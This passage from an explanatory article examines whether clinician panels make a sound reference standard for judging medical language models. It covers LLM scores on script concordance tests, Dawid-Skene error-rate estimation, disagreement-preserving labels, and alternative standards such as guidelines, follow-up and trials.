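*Pain Management in Older Adults*, which relies on a panel of 13 geriatricians, describes its scores as agreement with pooled expert opinion rather than with an external standard.

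### Language models on script concordance tests

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025) collects 750 of these questions from ten sets and compares language models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored highest of four models, with 63.6%. The models equalled or beat the students on several of the tests but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

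PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a later, expanded version by McCoy and colleagues, which covered ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored 67.8%, GPT-4o 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Models trained to reason chose −2 and +2 too often and failed to recognise findings that should have changed nothing. The summary suggests that training in step-by-step reasoning may make models less flexible about uncertain cases. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 is also a reasoning model and scored highest.

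These answers plausibly reflect overconfidence, which would be worrying in clinical use. But the scoring gives anyone less credit for choosing the ends of the scale, so a model can lose marks for exaggerating the strength of a correct judgement as well as for misunderstanding the case. Scoring direction and strength separately would show how much of the gap comes from each. The attending physicians may also have had an advantage over the models because the panels that set the key were experienced clinicians like them. Some of their lead could come from habits they share with the panels, as well as from better reasoning.

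### Estimating error rates without knowing the answers

A majority vote gives a careless clinician as much influence as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each rater's error rates and the probable true answers from the ratings alone. In its example, five anaesthetists rated the fitness of 45 patients for a general anaesthetic on a scale from 1 to 4, and nobody knew the true ratings.

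The method starts with a guess at each patient's true rating, such as the most common rating. It then compares each anaesthetist's ratings with those guesses to estimate how often that person makes each kind of error, such as giving a 2 to a patient who is really a 1. Next it revises the guesses, giving more weight to the anaesthetists who seem more reliable. It repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

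This can overturn a majority. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be correct, one clinician is right 95% of the time and two others are right 65% of the time. If the first says yes and the others say no, the probability of yes is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.35 \times 0.35}{0.95 \times 0.35 \times 0.35 + 0.05 \times 0.65 \times 0.65} = 0.85$$

Multiplying the clinicians' probabilities in this way is legitimate only if they err independently once the true answer is fixed. The full model makes the same assumption. In the form given by the manual for Stan, a programming language for statistics, the probability of all the ratings is

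$$\prod_{i} \sum_{k} \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of cases whose true answer is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$ is the chance that rater $j$ gives case $i$ the recorded rating $y_{ij}$ if its true answer is $k$. The assumption is in the last product, over raters.

Dawid and Skene's method fails when clinicians tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases. For the panel of three with the misleading cases, if yes and no are correct equally often in both types of case, the method would estimate, given enough cases, that each clinician is right 89% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. It would put the chance that a unanimous verdict is correct at 99.8%, when 11% of those verdicts are wrong. The method's statistical model would also fit the votes perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

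Adding a clinician who is never wrong would not fix the method, which would probably rate that clinician as slightly less reliable than the others. The new clinician would agree with each colleague on 80% of cases, while the colleagues agree with one another on 81%.

A larger panel could reveal that the errors are not independent, because the votes would fall into a pattern that a model with independent errors can't reproduce. But the votes still wouldn't show which verdicts are wrong, because a misleading case on which 80% of clinicians choose the wrong answer produces the same votes as a moderately hard case on which 80% choose the right one. Telling the two apart requires some cases whose answers come from outside the panel.

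### Keeping the disagreement in the label

A developer who can't tell whether the majority or the minority is right can record both views. Borgohain and Mariathas trace this idea through research on language data. In their account, Aroyo and Welty disputed the assumption that every item has one true label, Basile and colleagues argued that evaluations should model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus, and Uma and colleagues surveyed ways of training models on disagreement.

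The simplest way is to use the shares of the vote as the label. If $q_k$ is the share of clinicians who chose answer $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives it, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

The loss is smallest when the model's predicted chance of approval equals the share of clinicians who approve. If eight of ten clinicians approve an answer, predicting an 80% chance of approval gives a loss of 0.50, while predicting 99% gives 0.93.

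Many projects do not keep the information this requires. For *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five specialists discussed each of 110 images until they were unanimous. The researchers did not keep the individual opinions, so nobody can now find out which images the specialists first disagreed on.

Small panels also give poor estimates of the share of clinicians who would approve an answer. If 80% of the profession would approve it, three clinicians chosen at random will still be unanimous 52% of the time. With two graders, as in most HealthBench cases, the only possible shares are 0%, 50% and 100%. A model can estimate the share better by learning from many similar cases, if disagreement follows a pattern. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by Raghu and colleagues in which predictions of expert disagreement about photographs of diabetic eye disease scored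 0.78, where guessing scores 0.5. The best result for HealthBench was 0.58, so this approach looks more promising for standardised images than for open-ended advice.

Training may also fail to preserve the split in the panel's opinions. Under GRPO, training on the judgments of a panel divided two to one can produce a policy that gives the majority's answer 94% of the time. A developer who wants patients to know about the disagreement would have to reward answers that describe it.

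A distribution of the panel's answers doesn't correct a shared error either. On the misleading cases, it would put 80% on the wrong answer. But it records the 20% who were right, which a majority vote discards, so someone who later obtains better evidence can review those cases first.

### Evidence from outside the panel

Several other standards could replace a panel or check it, but each can be wrong. For the man on warfarin they would work as follows:

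| Standard | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Whether it recommends an extra clotting test | Its writers may have had little evidence |
| Test result | How fast his blood clots after a week on paracetamol | The result may be normal that week and not the next |
| Later events in his record | Whether his own doctor ordered the test | The doctor may have forgotten it |
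| His outcome | Whether he had a serious bleed | He may escape by luck, or bleed for another reason |
| Randomised trial | Whether paracetamol strengthens warfarin more than a placebo does | The average effect may not apply to him |

Guidelines are the easiest standard to check a panel against, because reviewers can see which version a developer applied. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a suggestion by Mutisya and colleagues that relying on expert opinion instead of versioned guidelines may increase disagreement. But expert committees write the guidelines, so checking a panel against one may only compare two groups with the same beliefs, as it would have if the stroke doctors had been checked against the stocking guideline.

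A test result doesn't depend on the panel's opinion, but tests also make errors. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (2026) treats recognising that the current standard is imperfect as a separate step in replacing it. Researchers sometimes combine several test results using a fixed rule, such as counting an infection as present if either a culture or a genetic test is positive. Bertens and colleagues note that such a rule is transparent and applies to every patient in the same way, but can use only a few kinds of information.

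Later events in the record are easy to obtain for thousands of patients, which is why CLR-voyance could build its rubrics from them. Nagar and colleagues call the care that followed "the one ground truth available for a single patient". The record shows what the team did, but the team may have been wrong, because each decision was made by one or a few clinicians who may have followed the same mistaken guideline as everyone else. For example, before 2009, the records of many stroke patients would have shown a nurse fitting compression stockings, and many of those patients recovered.

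A panel can also wait and judge using later information. *Symptom checkers*, a 2026 paper on apps that advise people about their symptoms, recommends this "delayed-type reference standard". After a set period, clinicians review what happened and decide which diagnosis and level of urgency would have been appropriate. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of fainting, used a similar method. If the treating doctor's diagnosis matched both a research doctor's and the diagnosis after a year of follow-up, the researchers accepted it. Three outside specialists reviewed the remaining patients.

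Follow-up lets a panel correct mistakes that become apparent later, such as a missed cancer. It is expensive, and patients who drop out may differ from those who stay. Hindsight can also bias reviewers, because a reasonable decision can look careless once they know that the patient died.

Outcomes matter most to patients, but one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose leaving out the clotting test raises the risk of a serious bleed over a year from 2% to 4%. Then about 96 of every 100 men who get the worse advice will still have no serious bleed that year. A study would need about 1,140 men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Without randomisation, it would also have to adjust for doctors ordering more tests for sicker patients, which can make testing look harmful.

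Randomised trials solve that problem, and they exposed the reversals. But they cover only a small share of the questions a medical model receives, and they often exclude older patients with several illnesses. A single trial can also be wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues identified 415 possible reversals and dropped 19 because systematic reviews contradicted them. Of the remaining 396, systematic reviews confirmed 53% and were inconclusive for 28%, and the rest had no review.

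### When a panel is the best standard available

Defenders of panels can accept all this and still argue that nothing better exists for many questions. Bertens and colleagues call panel diagnosis a respected solution when there is no single reliable test. Unlike a fixed rule, experts can weigh each finding in the context of the others, as clinicians do in practice.

The reply is strongest for conditions that clinicians define by a pattern of symptoms. No laboratory test can confirm major depression, so careful clinicians applying the agreed criteria come as close to a correct answer as anyone can. They can still misapply the criteria, and the criteria can be poor. *Reply to Schouten et al.* (2026) defends an expert panel as the standard for nociplastic pain, which arises from altered pain processing without clear damage to tissue or nerves. It also concedes that the panel and the criteria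 under test drew on the same ideas about the condition, which may have inflated the agreement between them.

A panel is also a good standard for questions about clinicians themselves, such as whether they could act on an answer during a busy clinic. The panel's opinion is direct evidence on these questions, as long as its members resemble the people who will use the model. Patients are better judges of whether a patient would understand the answer.

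Where no trial or test has settled a factual question, experienced clinicians may still give the best available estimate. That estimate is a prediction of what better evidence would show, so a developer should store it with the clinicians' stated certainty and replace it when that evidence arrives. When the clinicians disagree about a matter of principle, such as how far to respect a patient's refusal of treatment, a panel can establish which courses of action competent clinicians would defend, but a majority vote does not make one of them correct.

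The reply fails for questions that existing evidence can answer. Whether paracetamol strengthens warfarin is a pharmacological question, and three clinicians who think the blood test is unnecessary have no special authority on it. A single rubric can contain both questions like this and matters of judgement. In the rubric for the man on warfarin, a developer should check the criterion about the clotting test against trials and drug-interaction data, but can reasonably let clinicians and patients decide how much weight to give plain language.
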